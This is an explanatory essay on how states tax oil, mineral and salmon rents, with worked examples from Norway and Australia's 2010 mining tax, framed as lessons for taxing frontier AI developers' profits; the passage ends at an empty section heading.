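# Lessons from oil and mineral rent taxation for capturing frontier AI surplus

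## Economic rent and the ways states tax it

Oil, gas and minerals often sell for far more than it costs to find and extract them. Resource rent taxation is how a state, usually the legal owner of what lies underground, takes a share of the difference. According to the International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries* (2012), extraction supplies over half of government revenue in many petroleum-rich countries and over 20% in mining countries. Proposals made in 2025 and 2026 would apply similar taxes and public funds to the companies that train the most capable AI models. Both the existing taxes and the new proposals rely on the economic concept of rent, which is only distantly related to what a tenant pays.

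### What counts as rent

Economic rent is income above the minimum needed to induce an owner to supply a resource or an investor to make an investment. The English economist David Ricardo explained it in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) with three grades of land, which yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter was eight bushels) for the same outlay of capital and labour. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays for it. When a growing population has to farm the second grade as well, a farmer does equally well working that land for free or paying ten quarters a year for the best land, so the owner of the best land can charge ten. Once the third grade comes into use, the best land earns twenty quarters in rent and the second grade ten, while the third, as the worst land in use, earns no rent.

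The price of corn has to cover costs on the worst land in use. Rent results from that price and does not help set it. As Ricardo put it, "Corn is not high because a rent is paid." If every landlord gave up his rent, bread would cost the same and some farmers would be richer. Similarly, if the world needs oil from a field that costs $60 a barrel to produce, a field that costs $15 earns $45 of rent on each barrel. Those costs include a normal return, which is the risk-adjusted return an investor requires before committing money.

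Besides rent from differences in quality, a deposit can earn scarcity rent because the total stock is finite. A barrel sold today cannot be sold later, so even the owner of the field with the highest costs will sell only at a price above the cost of extraction. In Harold Hotelling's standard model, published in 1931, the price net of extraction cost rises at the rate of interest, since otherwise owners would gain by selling everything now or by waiting. Monopoly rent arises when a cartel, a patent holder or a sole supplier raises the price by keeping output below the competitive level.

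Quasi-rent is income that looks like economic rent once an investment exists, but that the investor had to expect beforehand to justify the cost and risk. Suppose a company spends 100 on a mine that brings in 112 a year later. Once the 100 is spent, the company will keep the mine open for any positive sum, so the state could apparently take nearly all of the 112 without reducing output. But the company would never have dug the mine without the prospect of recovering its 100 and earning a normal return. If a normal return is 10%, 110 of the 112 is quasi-rent and 2 is economic rent. Ricardo drew much the same distinction using two neighbouring farms, one bare and one with barns, drains and fences. The tenant pays more for the second, but the extra is a return on the capital invested in the improvements.

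Failed exploration makes rent harder to identify. If one well in ten strikes oil and each costs 10, the successful well must earn 100 plus a normal return before the ten together have earned any rent. A tax office that looked only at the successful well would see a large profit. Boadway and Keen (2014), in *Rent Taxes and Royalties in Designing Fiscal Regimes for Non-Renewable Resources*, consider the extreme case in which nobody knows anything about where the oil is. Companies would then keep entering until exploration earned no expected profit, and a rent tax would raise nothing on average. In practice, geological surveys and other companies' finds give some guidance, so expected rents are positive.

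The distinction between pure rent and quasi-rent determines how a tax affects investment. Let V be the present value of a project, meaning its future receipts minus its costs, converted into today's money at the investor's required rate of return. A tax at rate τ (tau) on pure rent leaves the investor with (1 − τ) × V. If V is positive, so is the investor's share, and the plan that maximizes V also maximizes that share. Boadway and Keen prove that such a tax does not change a company's choices of how much to invest, how fast to extract and when to close. A tax on quasi-rent also leaves the existing mine running, which is why it tempts governments. But it reduces the next investor's return below the level that investor requires, so the damage comes years later, when new mines are not opened.

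### The instruments

Write R for a project's revenue in a year and C for everything the company spends on the project in that year, investment included.

A royalty is a charge on the quantity or value of output, whatever the cost of producing it. With a rate ρ (rho), a price P and a quantity Q:

royalty = ρ × P × Q

Some states instead charge a fixed sum per tonne or barrel. Either way, the state receives money as soon as production starts. It bears the risk that output will be lower than expected and, where the charge is on value, that prices will fall. The company bears all the risk of high costs.

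A cash-flow tax is a tax on receipts minus all spending in the year it occurs:

tax = τ × (R − C)

While the company is building, C exceeds R, so the tax is negative. In the symmetric version, which economists call the Brown tax after a 1948 proposal, the state then pays the company. At a rate of 40%, the state in effect puts up 40% of the money, takes 40% of the proceeds and bears 40% of any loss. It may wait years before it has received more than it has paid out. Governments rarely accept those terms, and Boadway and Keen could name only Norway as a state that fully refunded exploration losses.

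The Australian economists Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a way round the refunds in 1975. Their resource rent tax begins only after costs, increased yearly by a set rate, have come back to the company. That yearly percentage, the uplift u, makes up for delay and risk. With D as the stock of unused deductions from earlier years:

tax = τ × (R − C − D), or zero if the result is negative

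next year's D = (1 + u) × (D + C − R), or zero if the result is negative

Australia has charged a tax of this kind on offshore petroleum since the late 1980s. The state never has to pay companies for their losses, but it collects the tax late, and on a large project the deductions can absorb all revenue for many years. Nassios (2026) points out in *Structural Limits to Resource Rent Taxation* that the company bears more of the downside than under a true cash-flow tax, because deductions have value only if later profits are large enough to use them.

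Under production sharing, which is common in petroleum, the company pays all the costs and receives part of the output, "cost oil", to recover them. The two sides divide the remainder, "profit oil". If g is the state's share of profit oil:

state's receipt = g × (R − cost oil)

Contracts usually cap cost oil at some percentage of each year's output, so that there is always some profit oil to divide. Benninger, Devlin and colleagues (2024), in *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries*, show that the cap works as a hidden royalty while it binds:

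minimum royalty = ρ + (1 − ρ) × (1 − cap) × g

With a 5% royalty, a 60% cap and a 50% state share, the state takes 24% of the first barrel, long before the company has recovered its investment. After that, the contract works more like a profits tax. Many contracts raise the state's share as daily output grows, or as the company's cumulative revenue rises relative to its cumulative costs. The company bears the risk of failure, since the state has put in no money.

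States can also own part of the project. If the state pays for a fraction s of the shares and meets s of all later costs, its position is s × (R − C), which is equivalent to a Brown tax. Many governments prefer not to pay, so in a carried interest the company advances the state's portion of the costs and recovers it from the state's later profits. Boadway and Keen treat this too as a Brown tax, provided the state pays interest on the advance. Free shares give the state part of the dividends without any payment, so they have the same effect as a tax on dividends. *The Future of Resource Taxation* (Readhead, Tarus and colleagues, 2023) calls dividends an unreliable source of revenue because shareholders are paid only when the company declares a dividend.

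An auction of licences brings the money forward to the first day. A company will bid up to the expected present value of the project after all later taxes:

highest bid = expected V − expected present value of later taxes

The winner of an auction takes on all the risk of geology and price, as well as the risk that a future government will change the terms, and a company that fears these risks will bid less. If bidding is competitive, an auction can capture rent as efficiently as a rent tax, but it cannot capture rent that another charge already takes. Boadway and Keen cite an estimate that when the Canadian province of Alberta raised its oil and gas royalties in 2007, bids for new leases fell by almost enough to cancel the gain. Emerson and Garnaut (1984), in *Mineral Leasing Policy*, found that the right balance between bidding and a rent tax depends heavily on how investors allow for risk.

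### One project under four taxes

If a project costs 100 now and returns 150 in a year, and the investor requires a 10% return, its net present value is 150 / 1.1 − 100, or about 36.4, all of which is rent.

Suppose a project costs 100 now and brings in 150 in a year, and the discount rate is 10%. Under a 40% cash-flow tax, the state pays 40 now and receives 60 in a year. In present value it gains 60 / 1.1 − 40, or about 14.5, which is 40% of the rent. Under a 40% rent tax with a 10% uplift, the state pays nothing now. In a year the company deducts 110, its cost plus the uplift, and pays 16 in tax on the remaining 40. That tax is also worth about 14.5 today. If the legislature sets the uplift at 20%, the deduction rises to 120, the tax falls to 12, and the present value of the state's take drops to about 10.9.

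Now let the project return only 112. It is still worth building, but its present value is just 1.8.

| Tax | State's present value, project returning 150 | Investor's present value, project returning 150 | Investor's present value, project returning 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.4 | 1.8 |
| 40% cash-flow tax | 14.5 | 21.8 | 1.1 |
| 40% rent tax, 10% uplift | 14.5 | 21.8 | 1.1 |
| 40% rent tax, 20% uplift | 10.9 | 25.5 | 1.8 |
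| 20% royalty | 27.3 | 9.1 | −18.5 (not built) |

The royalty takes 22.4 of the 112 and leaves the investor with less than the original outlay, so the project does not go ahead. The rent tax takes only 0.8, so the project does go ahead. Lower royalty rates would also stop it. A royalty of 10.7% raises the same 14.5 from the rich project as the rent tax does, but still stops the poor one. Readhead and colleagues give 2% to 6% of gross sales as the typical range for mining royalties, and even a 2% royalty would take 2.24 from the poor project, which has only 2 to spare.

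The cash-flow tax and the rent tax match in the table as long as the uplift equals the investor's required return and the investor is certain to use its losses.

An uplift that is too high leaves some rent untaxed, as the 20% case shows. It also encourages excessive early spending, which the industry calls gold-plating. An uplift that is too low taxes the normal return. Several countries use a version with no uplift, in which tax starts as soon as cumulative revenue exceeds cumulative cost. At a 40% rate, this version would take 4.8 from the project returning 112 and leave the investor with 107.2, less than the 110 required.

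Economists disagree about the right rate. The 1975 proposal used the company's own cost of funds, including risk, so the rate varied from firm to firm. Boadway and Keen favour the risk-free interest rate. They reason that if the state guarantees the company can eventually use every deduction, a deduction is as safe as a government bond, and the company needs only a bond's interest for waiting. Both rules give 10% in the example because nothing in it is uncertain. Garnaut and Clunies Ross (1979) conceded in *The Neutrality of the Resource Rent Tax* that strict neutrality would require setting the terms separately for each investment, which would take a great deal of information and leave businesses less sure of what they would owe.

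The condition about losses matters because a rent tax that doesn't refund them can deter a worthwhile investment. Suppose a mine costs 100 and has an even chance of returning 230 or nothing. The average return is 115, so an investor who cares only about averages and requires 10% should build it, for a gain of 4.5 in present value. Under the symmetric cash-flow tax, the investor puts in 60, can expect 69 back, and still gains 2.7. Under the rent tax with a 10% uplift and no refund, the investor keeps 182 after tax if the mine succeeds and nothing if it fails. The average is 91, which is less than the mine cost. Restoring the gain of 2.7 would take an uplift of 120%, and no tax office could know the odds well enough to set that rate.

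Lund (2015), in *Optimal resource rent taxation when nations are credit constrained*, concludes that a resource rent tax is neutral only if the state guarantees to offset losses, with payouts if necessary, and that many states cannot or will not take on that risk. A cheaper remedy is to let a company deduct the losses of a failed project from the profits of its successful ones, but this helps a large firm with many mines far more than a newcomer with one.

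### Why states still charge royalties

Nearly every mining country has a royalty, even though royalties discourage investment. They also cause mines to close while the ore is still worth more than the cost of digging it, because the royalty comes on top of that cost. A fixed charge per tonne leads companies to leave poorer ore in the ground. It can also slow extraction, since a company lowers the present value of its bill by delaying production. Oil is a partial exception, because pressure in the well largely determines the pace.

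One reason is that a royalty brings in money from the first shipment, while a tax on profits may bring in nothing for years, and a poor country with little access to credit may not be able to wait. Another reason is political. A government that has collected nothing from a decade of exports will have trouble explaining uplift to voters.

The other reason is that royalties are easier to audit. To check a royalty, officials need to know how much left the mine and what it was worth. To check a profits tax, they also need to know the company's costs, which the company knows far better than they do.

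The difficulty is worst inside multinational companies, because of transfer pricing. A transfer price is the price one part of a company charges another. A mine can sell ore worth 100 to its own trading arm in a low-tax country for 80, which shifts 20 of profit there. It can also shift profit by overpaying sister companies for equipment, management services or loans. Tax law generally requires the price that unrelated firms would have agreed, but for many goods and services there is no comparable sale between unrelated firms. Readhead and colleagues cite an IMF estimate that African countries lose up to US$730 million a year in mining revenue to profit shifting. They also surveyed 97 officials from 49 countries, many of whom named weak transfer pricing rules as the main policy obstacle to collecting mining revenue. Underpriced sales reduce what a royalty on value collects, but inflated costs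 do not, and neither affects a royalty per tonne.

Overstated costs give governments a reason to combine a royalty with a cash-flow tax, one that does not depend on impatience. Boadway and Keen model a company that reports higher costs than it incurs. Suppose the cash-flow tax is 40% and the company overstates its costs by 10%. Each 100 of real spending then saves it 44 in tax, while each 100 of revenue is taxed at only 40, so it spends too much. Adding a 4% royalty raises the tax on that revenue to 44, and the two taxes together work like a 44% rent tax with accurately reported costs. Setting the royalty exactly right would require officials to know how much each company exaggerates, which they do not, but a modest royalty reduces the incentive to overspend.

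Benninger and colleagues recommend a combination of three taxes for many countries. A royalty on value guarantees some revenue whenever there is production. The ordinary company income tax taxes the normal return on shareholders' money, as in every other industry, and a resource rent tax takes a further share of the rent. They advise keeping the rent tax rate well below 100%, because the state cannot see some of a company's real costs and a very high rate rewards avoidance. The mix also depends on what a government can administer. In IMF modelling of a mine with a 5% royalty and a 30% income tax, income tax brings in about half of the state's revenue and royalties about a fifth. Readhead and colleagues report that many developing countries get a much smaller share of their mining revenue from income tax than such models predict, and rely more on royalties.

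No choice of tax instrument removes a government's temptation to change the terms after companies have invested. In Boadway and Keen's model, a government that relies on royalties has a reason to break its promise, but one with a proper rent tax does not. It set the rate at the point where another unit of revenue was worth exactly as much to it as another unit of company profit, and that remains true after the investment. But this result assumes that the same government, with the same priorities, stays in charge for the life of the mine. Companies do not assume this, so they ask for written guarantees of stable terms or for a higher return.

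All of these tools depend on a deposit that cannot move, output that officials can weigh or meter, and costs they can at least roughly check. AI developers sell a service that runs on chips and data centres in many countries, and much of what they earn may be quasi-rent on very large and risky investments. It is therefore unclear which of the tools would work on their profits.

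## Norway: taxes on petroleum and salmon, and the oil fund

Norway's petroleum tax comes close to the symmetric cash-flow tax that most governments refuse to adopt. The state bears most of what oil companies spend offshore, including on wells that find nothing, and takes the same share of what they earn. It also owns part of many fields and saves the proceeds in the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. Since 2023 Norway has charged a similar tax on salmon farming, where the rent comes from a limited number of licences rather than from a deposit.

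### How the petroleum tax works

Oil companies pay two taxes on their Norwegian profits. One is the ordinary company tax of 22%, which other industries also pay. The other is a special tax of 71.8%, which, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, an official guide, exists because petroleum earns extraordinary returns. The rates do not add up to 93.8%, because a company deducts its company tax before working out the special tax. On a profit of 100:

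company tax = 0.22 × 100 = 22

special tax = 0.718 × (100 − 22) = 56

total = 22 + 56 = 78

A company deducts the cost of a platform from its company tax base in equal parts over six years, but since 2022 it has deducted the whole cost from its special tax base in the year it spends the money. If a company with plenty of other income spends 600 on a platform, it saves 0.718 × 600, or about 431, in special tax that year. The yearly company tax deduction of 100 saves it 22, but a lower company tax bill means a higher special tax bill, so the net saving is only 6.2 a year, or 37 over six years. The total saving is 468, which is 78% of 600. The state therefore bears the same share of costs as it takes of profits, and it pays most of its share in the first year.

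Companies cannot deduct interest when calculating the special tax. The state has in effect already funded 71.8% of the investment, so a deduction for borrowing costs would compensate the company twice.

The special tax shrinks an investor's stake in a project but not the rate of return on it, so it gives no reason to drop the project. The project in the earlier example costs 100 and brings in 150 a year later. Assuming for simplicity that the company pays its company tax, 22% of the profit of 50, in the second year, it would put in 100 and get back 139 without the special tax. With the special tax, the state contributes 71.8 at the start and takes 99.8 at the end, so the company puts in 28.2 and gets back 39.2. The return is 39% in both cases.

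The company tax can still do so. On the poorer project, which returned 112, it would take 2.6 and leave 109.4, just short of the 110 the investor required. Strictly, only the special tax is neutral, although Norwegian Petroleum describes the whole system that way. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance claimed neutrality only for the special tax when it proposed the current rules in *Proposed amendment to the petroleum taxation system* (2021).

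Losses get similar treatment. A company can set exploration costs, or losses from one field, against its income from any other field on the Norwegian shelf. That is enough for a large producer, but a newcomer has no other income. If it spends 100 on a dry well, the state pays it 71.8 in cash at the following year's tax settlement. The company must wait for the remaining 6.2 of tax relief, without interest, until it has profits subject to company tax. Before 2022 explorers could get that part paid out too, and the ministry accepted that some would have less cash under the new rules. Even so, a company with no production gets nearly as much support for a risky well as an established producer does.

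The 2022 reform also settled a long argument about uplift. Under the previous permanent rules, companies spread their special tax deductions over six years and received an uplift of 5.2% of the investment in each of the first four years to make up for the wait. In a neutral system, the deductions for an investment of 100 are worth 100 in present value. The old deductions were worth about 115 at a discount rate of 2%, which made them a subsidy, and about 98 at a rate of 10%, which made them slightly too small. Several companies told the government that they used high rates, and the two sides had no agreed way to resolve the disagreement. The reform introduced an immediate deduction, which is worth the same at any discount rate. The ministry expected the change to bring in about NOK 7 billion more over time from investments made in 2022, although revenue would fall in the first few years because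 the state would bear its share of the costs sooner.

### Norm prices

A 78% tax gives companies a strong reason to move profits abroad. Suppose a company sells oil worth $75 a barrel to its own refinery for $70, and the refinery is in a country with a 25% profits tax. The company saves $3.90 in Norwegian tax on each barrel and pays $1.25 more abroad.

Norway prevents this by taxing crude oil at a norm price set by the state instead of the price on the company's invoice. A public body, the Petroleum Price Council, sets norm prices for different types and qualities of petroleum after collecting information from the companies and meeting with them. It aims for the price that two unrelated companies would have agreed on. In the example, Norway would tax the company on $75 regardless of what its refinery paid.

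Norm prices suit crude oil because unrelated companies trade comparable grades, whose prices the council can use as a benchmark. For gas, Norway uses the actual sales prices. Norm prices don't stop companies from overstating their costs. A company that overstates its spending by 100 saves 78 in tax, so the authorities must still check what companies paid, often to their own affiliates, for rigs, services and equipment.

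### The state as part-owner

Tax brings in little more than half of Norway's petroleum revenue. Most of the rest comes from the State's Direct Financial Interest, a portfolio of shares in fields, pipelines and onshore plants. The state set it up in 1985 by splitting the holdings of its oil company, Statoil (now Equinor), according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*. A separate state company, Petoro, has managed the portfolio since Equinor listed on the stock market in 2001. At the end of 2024, the portfolio included interests in 183 production licences and 44 producing fields.

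The state sets its share when it awards a licence, and the share varies from field to field. It then pays that share of investment and running costs and receives the same share of the income. The Norwegian government's *Overview of the tax system* compares the arrangement to a cash-flow tax on a single field. Because the state pays the same bills as its partners, it should also see costs more clearly than a tax office can from company accounts.

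Norway also owns 67% of Equinor and receives dividends like any other shareholder. The official estimates for 2025 divide the money as follows.

| Source of state revenue | 2025, NOK billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on profits | 373.1 | 56.9% |
| Shares in fields and pipelines | 238.9 | 36.4% |
| Equinor dividend | 34.6 | 5.3% |
| Environmental taxes and area fees | 9.2 | 1.4% |
| Total | 655.8 | 100% |

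Petoro later reported a slightly higher figure of NOK 243 billion for the field shares. In August 2026 it valued the whole portfolio at NOK 1.41 trillion, or about $150 billion, according to OE Digital's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b* (2026).

Together, the tax and the state's shares can leave private investors with very little of a field's profit. Suppose the state holds 30% of a field directly, Equinor 40% and private companies 30%. The state receives 30 of every 100 in profit as an owner and 54.6 in tax on the other 70. Equinor keeps 8.8 after tax, of which 5.9 belongs to the state through its 67% shareholding. This gives the state a claim on about 90 of the 100. Private companies still invest on these terms because the state has also paid most of the costs.

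Revenue rises and falls with prices, with no need for new legislation. In late 2025 the government expected NOK 521 billion from petroleum in 2026. By May, the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) put the figure at 686 billion, almost a third more. Production was expected to stay flat, so higher prices presumably account for most of the increase. The tax on 2026 profits alone will come to about NOK 417 billion, up from 343 billion for 2025, according to the Norwegian Tax Administration's *Instalment Tax 2026*. A state that relied on a royalty or a low profits tax would have faced pressure to pass a windfall tax.

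### The 2020 relief

Norway departed from neutrality in 2020. The pandemic had cut demand for oil, and companies were postponing projects. In June parliament allowed them to deduct investments immediately from income subject to the special tax, with an uplift of 24%, so that spending 100 produced a deduction of 124. The government had proposed an uplift of 10%.

The relief covered all investments in 2020 and 2021. It also covered later spending, up to the planned start of production, on any project whose development plan reached the ministry before 2023 and was approved before 2024. Companies could also claim cash for the tax value of their losses in 2020 and 2021.

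Since companies no longer had to wait for their deductions, the uplift had nothing to make up for. The Green Party and a private citizen complained to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces European state aid rules in Norway, that the relief was an illegal subsidy. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Temporary amendments to the PTA (complaints)* (2022) sets out their arithmetic. At the special tax rate of the time, 56%, the uplift was worth 13.44 for every 100 invested:

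state's share of investment costs = 22 + 56 + 13.44 = 91.44%

state's share of profits = 22 + 56 = 78%

A company with enough taxable income therefore paid 8.56 of every 100 invested and kept 22% of the field's income after running costs. Ignoring the delay in company tax deductions, it broke even once that income, before tax, reached 39 in present value, so a project that lost society 61 of every 100 invested could still be worth building for the company. One of the complaints included a similar estimate, that the relief was equivalent to a pre-tax subsidy of 59% of the investment.

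That calculation compares the relief with a neutral tax. Compared with the old permanent rules, which were already generous at low discount rates, the relief was worth between 5 and 15 for every 100 invested, depending on the discount rate. The calculation also does not show that companies built bad projects. If they mainly built fields that would have been profitable anyway, the uplift transferred public money to their shareholders but did little to distort investment.

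The government defended the relief by arguing that companies were postponing even profitable projects, and that a collapse in orders would damage the industry's Norwegian suppliers. It also argued that the relief was open to every petroleum company on the same terms, and the Surveillance Authority accepted this in December 2022. A measure is state aid only if it favours some companies over others in a comparable position, and the authority compared oil companies only with each other. This test did not depend on whether the relief was neutral, so the ruling did not address the economic criticism.

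The government has since conceded part of that criticism, acknowledging in its overview of the tax system that the temporary deductions were worth more than those in a neutral petroleum tax. The government cut the uplift to 17.69% when the special tax rate rose, and then to 12.4% in the 2023 budget. At that level the uplift still added almost 9 kroner to the state's contribution for each 100 kroner invested. In May 2026 the Ministry of Energy expected investment to decline as large projects finished without new ones to replace them. Investment would decline in this way if the relief had brought projects forward, but also if there were a shortage of good discoveries.

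### What happens to the money

The state's petroleum revenue goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which Norwegians call the oil fund. The government made its first deposit, just under NOK 2 billion, on 30 May 1996, according to *The Finance Speech* by the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen (2026). By 30 September 2026 the fund was worth NOK 22,014 billion (about $2.3 trillion), according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is nearly NOK 4 million for each person in Norway.

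Each year the government also uses petroleum money to cover the part of its budget that other taxes do not. Any petroleum revenue left over goes into the fund, and if the revenue falls short, the state withdraws the difference from the fund. Norges Bank Investment Management, the central bank unit that runs the fund, reports in *The investments* that by June 2026 the state had paid in NOK 6,285 billion and taken out 687 billion. Investment returns had added 15,210 billion, about two-thirds of the fund's value at the time, and a weaker krone had added 1,965 billion.

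A spending rule limits what the government takes, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. If the estimate is right, the fund keeps its purchasing power indefinitely. The government assumed a 4% return when it adopted the rule in 2001 and lowered the figure to 3% in the 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. The lower estimate has proved cautious so far, as the fund has earned an average of 4.5% a year after inflation and costs since 1998.

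The rule separates public spending from the oil price. Expected revenue for 2026 rose from NOK 521 billion to 686 billion. Under the rule, saving the extra 165 billion raises the amount available for spending by only about NOK 5 billion a year, but permanently.

The spending rule is not legally binding and rests on agreement among the main parties. The government proposes to use NOK 608.4 billion, or 2.7% of the fund, in its 2027 budget (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). This is below the limit, but the fund's growth has made the state more dependent on it. The fund paid for about 15% of government spending in 2022 and now pays for roughly a quarter of the budget (DW, *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble*, 2026). The money supports general public services, and Norway, unlike Alaska, pays its citizens no annual dividend.

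The fund invests only outside Norway, because spending all the petroleum money at home would push up wages and prices and make it harder for other exporters to compete. The restriction also protects the fund from political capture, because ministers cannot use it to rescue a shipyard or buy into a favoured company. Parliament sets the legal framework, the Ministry of Finance chooses the benchmark index and the limits on risk, and the central bank invests within them. This leaves the managers little discretion and keeps costs down, to about 0.04% of the fund over the year to June 2026.

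### The fund's exposure to AI

Because the fund follows an index, the growth of AI companies alone has made it a major owner of them. In June 2026, shares made up 72% of the fund and technology companies made up 32% of those shares, so about 23% of the whole fund was in technology. Its largest holding was the chip maker Nvidia, followed by Microsoft and Apple (Fortune, 2026). The Nvidia stake, 1.28% of the company, was worth $62 billion, according to Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026). Technology shares returned 25% in the first half of 2026 and contributed to the fund's largest half-year profit ever.

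The same holdings could cause very large losses. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* models an "AI correction" in which investment in AI fails to raise productivity as investors expect. In this scenario, applied to the portfolio at the end of 2025, shares fall by 53%, bonds gain 10%, and the fund loses 35% of its value, or NOK 7,439 billion, which is more than all the money the state has ever paid in. The fund's managers consider such scenarios unlikely, but in August 2026 Tangen called a massive loss "not completely improbable".

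Under a strict 3% rule, a loss of that size would eventually cut yearly spending by about NOK 223 billion, more than a third of the amount in the 2027 budget. The government can spread the adjustment over several years, but it cannot easily avoid the risk. Karin Thorburn, an economist who served on a government panel on risks to the fund, told DW that the managers have almost no room to depart from the index. She thinks this is wise, because managers who bet against the market would be wrong as often as they were right.

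Owning these shares gives Norway part of AI companies' profits, but it does not capture rent as the petroleum tax does. The tax takes rent that would otherwise go to oil companies' owners, whereas the fund bought its shares at market prices, which already included the rents investors expected AI companies to earn. Norway gains when these companies do better than the market expected and loses when they do worse.

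### Rent created by salmon licences

Norway also taxes rent outside the petroleum industry. Its hydropower tax works much like the special petroleum tax. In 2022 the formal rate was 47.4%, but the effective rate was 37% because companies deducted their company tax first. The tax values electricity at the market price on the day. This is easy because identical electricity trades every hour on an exchange, whereas salmon proved much harder to value.

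A salmon farm needs a sheltered site with cold, clean water and a state licence. The state limits the number of licences and the weight of live fish each one allows in the sea, mainly because crowded farms spread parasites to wild salmon and pollute the fjords. Suppose a kilo of salmon costs 50 kroner to produce, including a normal return, and sells for 80. If anyone could start a farm, new farms would open until the price fell towards 50. The limit on licences prevents this, so existing farmers keep earning 30 kroner of rent on each kilo.

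Some of that rent comes from the natural advantages of the Norwegian coast, and some exists only because the state restricts production. Licence holders receive both. The state gave away most of the early licences, and companies later bought and sold them at high prices. When the state auctioned extra capacity in 2020, companies paid about NOK 6 billion, or around NOK 220,000 a tonne, for the right to keep some 27,000 more tonnes of fish in the sea. Those bids are good evidence that farmers expected to earn well above a normal return.

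In 2019 a government-appointed commission recommended a 40% rent tax on salmon farming. The industry fought it, and the government settled for a small charge per kilo. In September 2022 a new government proposed a 40% cash-flow tax from January 2023, which would have brought the total rate to 62% with company tax. The tax would have covered only the time the fish spend in the sea, and an allowance would have exempted small farms.

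The most heated dispute was over norm prices. The government planned to value salmon for tax purposes at exchange prices, much as it values oil and electricity. But farmers sell a large part of their fish on contracts that fix the price months in advance. A farmer who had agreed to sell at 70 kroner a kilo when the exchange price later reached 100 would owe tax on 30 kroner of income never received, which at a 40% rate meant 12 kroner of extra tax per kilo. Producers stopped offering fixed-price contracts, and processing plants that depended on them sent out layoff notices. The government gave way on existing contracts and later turned to an independent price council.

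Part of the difficulty was that salmon vary in size and quality, and a damaged fish sells for much less than a perfect one. The larger companies also slaughter, process and export their own fish. The tax covers only the sea phase, so someone has to put a value on the salmon as they leave the pen, before an integrated company has sold anything.

On the day of the proposal, shares in SalMar, one of the largest salmon producers, fell by about 30%, and those of its larger rival Mowi fell by about 20%. Companies froze investment plans, including a joint venture that SalMar had set up to farm salmon further offshore. Share prices would be expected to fall even under a perfectly neutral tax, because the state would take part of the rent that investors had counted on. The investment freeze is harder to interpret. A true cash-flow tax should not deter a profitable farm, but companies did not yet know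 how the state would price their fish. They also had an interest in making the proposal look damaging while parliament was considering it.

The government lacked a majority and had to negotiate. Its formal bill in March 2023 lowered the rate to 35%, and a deal with the Liberal Party in May cut it to 25%. As with oil, companies deduct their 22% company tax and then pay a formal rate of 32.1%, so the total rate is 22 + 0.321 × 78, or 47%. An allowance of NOK 70 million a year exempts most small farmers.

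The tax applied from 1 January 2023. Salmon spend more than a year in the sea, so farmers had already bought much of the feed for that year's harvest. They owed tax on the income from those fish but could not deduct the earlier costs, so it was not a true cash-flow tax for the first generation of salmon. Companies that had recently bought licences had a further grievance, because they needed the income to recover what they had paid the previous owners, or the state, for the right to earn the rent. For them, the tax fell partly on quasi-rent, while those who had sold their licences before September 2022 kept the full price.

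## Australia's mining tax, 2010 to 2014

In May 2010 the Australian government proposed to take 40% of the rent from almost all mining and to bear 40% of miners' losses. Within two months the prime minister had lost his job, and his successor had rewritten the tax with the three largest companies that would pay it. The new version started in July 2012 and raised very little, and parliament repealed it in 2014.

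### The Resource Super Profits Tax

Australia's states own most of the minerals on land and charge royalties for them. During the 2000s, Chinese demand pushed up iron ore and coal prices, and mining profits grew much faster than royalties. In December 2009 a review of the whole tax system, led by the head of the Treasury, Ken Henry, recommended replacing royalties with a national rent tax.

The Parliament of Australia's *Initial Summary of the Government Response to the Henry Tax Review Recommendations* (2010) describes a 40% tax on mining rent. If a project closed with unused losses, the federal government would refund 40% of them. Companies could deduct the rent tax from the income on which they paid company tax. With company tax at 25%, as the review recommended, the total tax rate on rent would be 55% (40 + 0.25 × 60).

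Instead of an immediate deduction like Norway's, the Henry Review wanted companies to write investments off gradually and to deduct interest, at the government bond rate, on the part not yet written off. Suppose a mine costs 100, the company writes off 50 a year, and the bond rate is 6%:

first deduction = 50 + 6% of 100 = 56

second deduction = 50 + 6% of 50 = 53

present value at 6% = 56 / 1.06 + 53 / 1.06² = 100

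The deductions are worth as much as an immediate write-off, so the tax is equivalent to a symmetric cash-flow tax, except that the government does not have to pay its share of the cost upfront.

Kevin Rudd's Labor government adopted most of this design as the Resource Super Profits Tax. The states would keep collecting royalties, and the federal government would refund them to the companies. The government justified the tax in *Benefiting from our Mineral Resources* (2010) by arguing that every extra dollar of royalties cost the community about 70 cents in lost investment and output. The Treasury's consultants predicted that the reform would eventually raise mining investment by 4.5% and mining employment by 7%. The government planned to spend the money on a company tax cut, retirement savings and infrastructure.

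Twenty economists signed a letter supporting the tax. They considered it neutral because of the promise to share losses, but miners placed almost no value on that promise.

One reason was that most of the early revenue would come from existing mines. Ergas, Harrison and Pincus (2010), in *Some economics of mining taxation*, pointed out that these mines were the projects that had succeeded. Companies had borne the cost of failed exploration alone, years earlier, and the government would now take 40% of the profits from the successful projects. Part of those profits was quasi-rent, a return on investment already made, and the government's promise to share future losses did not compensate companies for past ones.

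Companies also doubted that the government would ever pay the refunds. A refund might come due decades later, under a different government, and go to a company that had just failed. According to the Senate Economics References Committee, whose majority opposed the tax, the industry regarded the promise of refunds as unsustainable.

The case for using the bond rate depends on companies trusting the guarantee, so this doubt undermined it. A company that does not trust the guarantee will discount its deductions at its own cost of capital. At 12%, the two deductions above are worth about 92, not 100. Mondaq's *The Australian Government outlines brave and controversial initiative*, a commentary from the time, put the bond rate at about 5.5%, well below what miners paid for capital.

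Companies also could not deduct their actual interest payments, which was a problem for those that had borrowed heavily, such as the iron ore producer Fortescue Metals Group. Ergas and colleagues quote a Treasury estimate that the tax would cut Fortescue's cash flow by more than 100% in 2013–14.

### The campaign and the deal

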